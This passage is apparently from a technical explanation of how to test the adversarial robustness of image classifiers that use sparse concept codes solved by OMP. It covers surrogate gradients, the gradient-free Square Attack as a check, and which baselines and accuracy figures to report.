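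However, this gradient contains no information about concepts just outside the support, and OMP's weights can jump when the support changes, as when "white fur" replaced "thick fur" in the snow example. An attack should therefore also try to raise a rival atom's match with the residual above the winner's. Another option is to avoid differentiating through the solver. Li and colleagues' measures of concept overlap also had no useful gradient, so they used a smooth substitute to find promising changes, then judged each candidate by the original measure. For a sparse code, the atoms' similarities to x could serve as the substitute, with the real solver checking every result.

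Attacks without gradients are a useful check on gradient attacks. Steunou and colleagues included the Square Attack, which changes random squares of an image and uses only the model's output. If it succeeds more often than a gradient attack under the same limit on pixel changes, the gradient attack is probably failing for technical reasons, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Robust accuracy should also fall towards zero as the limit grows, since an attacker who can change pixels freely can replace the whole image.

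The most informative comparison is with a linear probe on x that uses the same encoder and training images, with an attack designed for each classifier. A classifier based on random atoms would show whether the named concepts contribute to robustness. Testers should report clean accuracy with every result, because a classifier that always gives the same answer resists every attack. They should also report how often an attack changes the listed concepts without changing the prediction.
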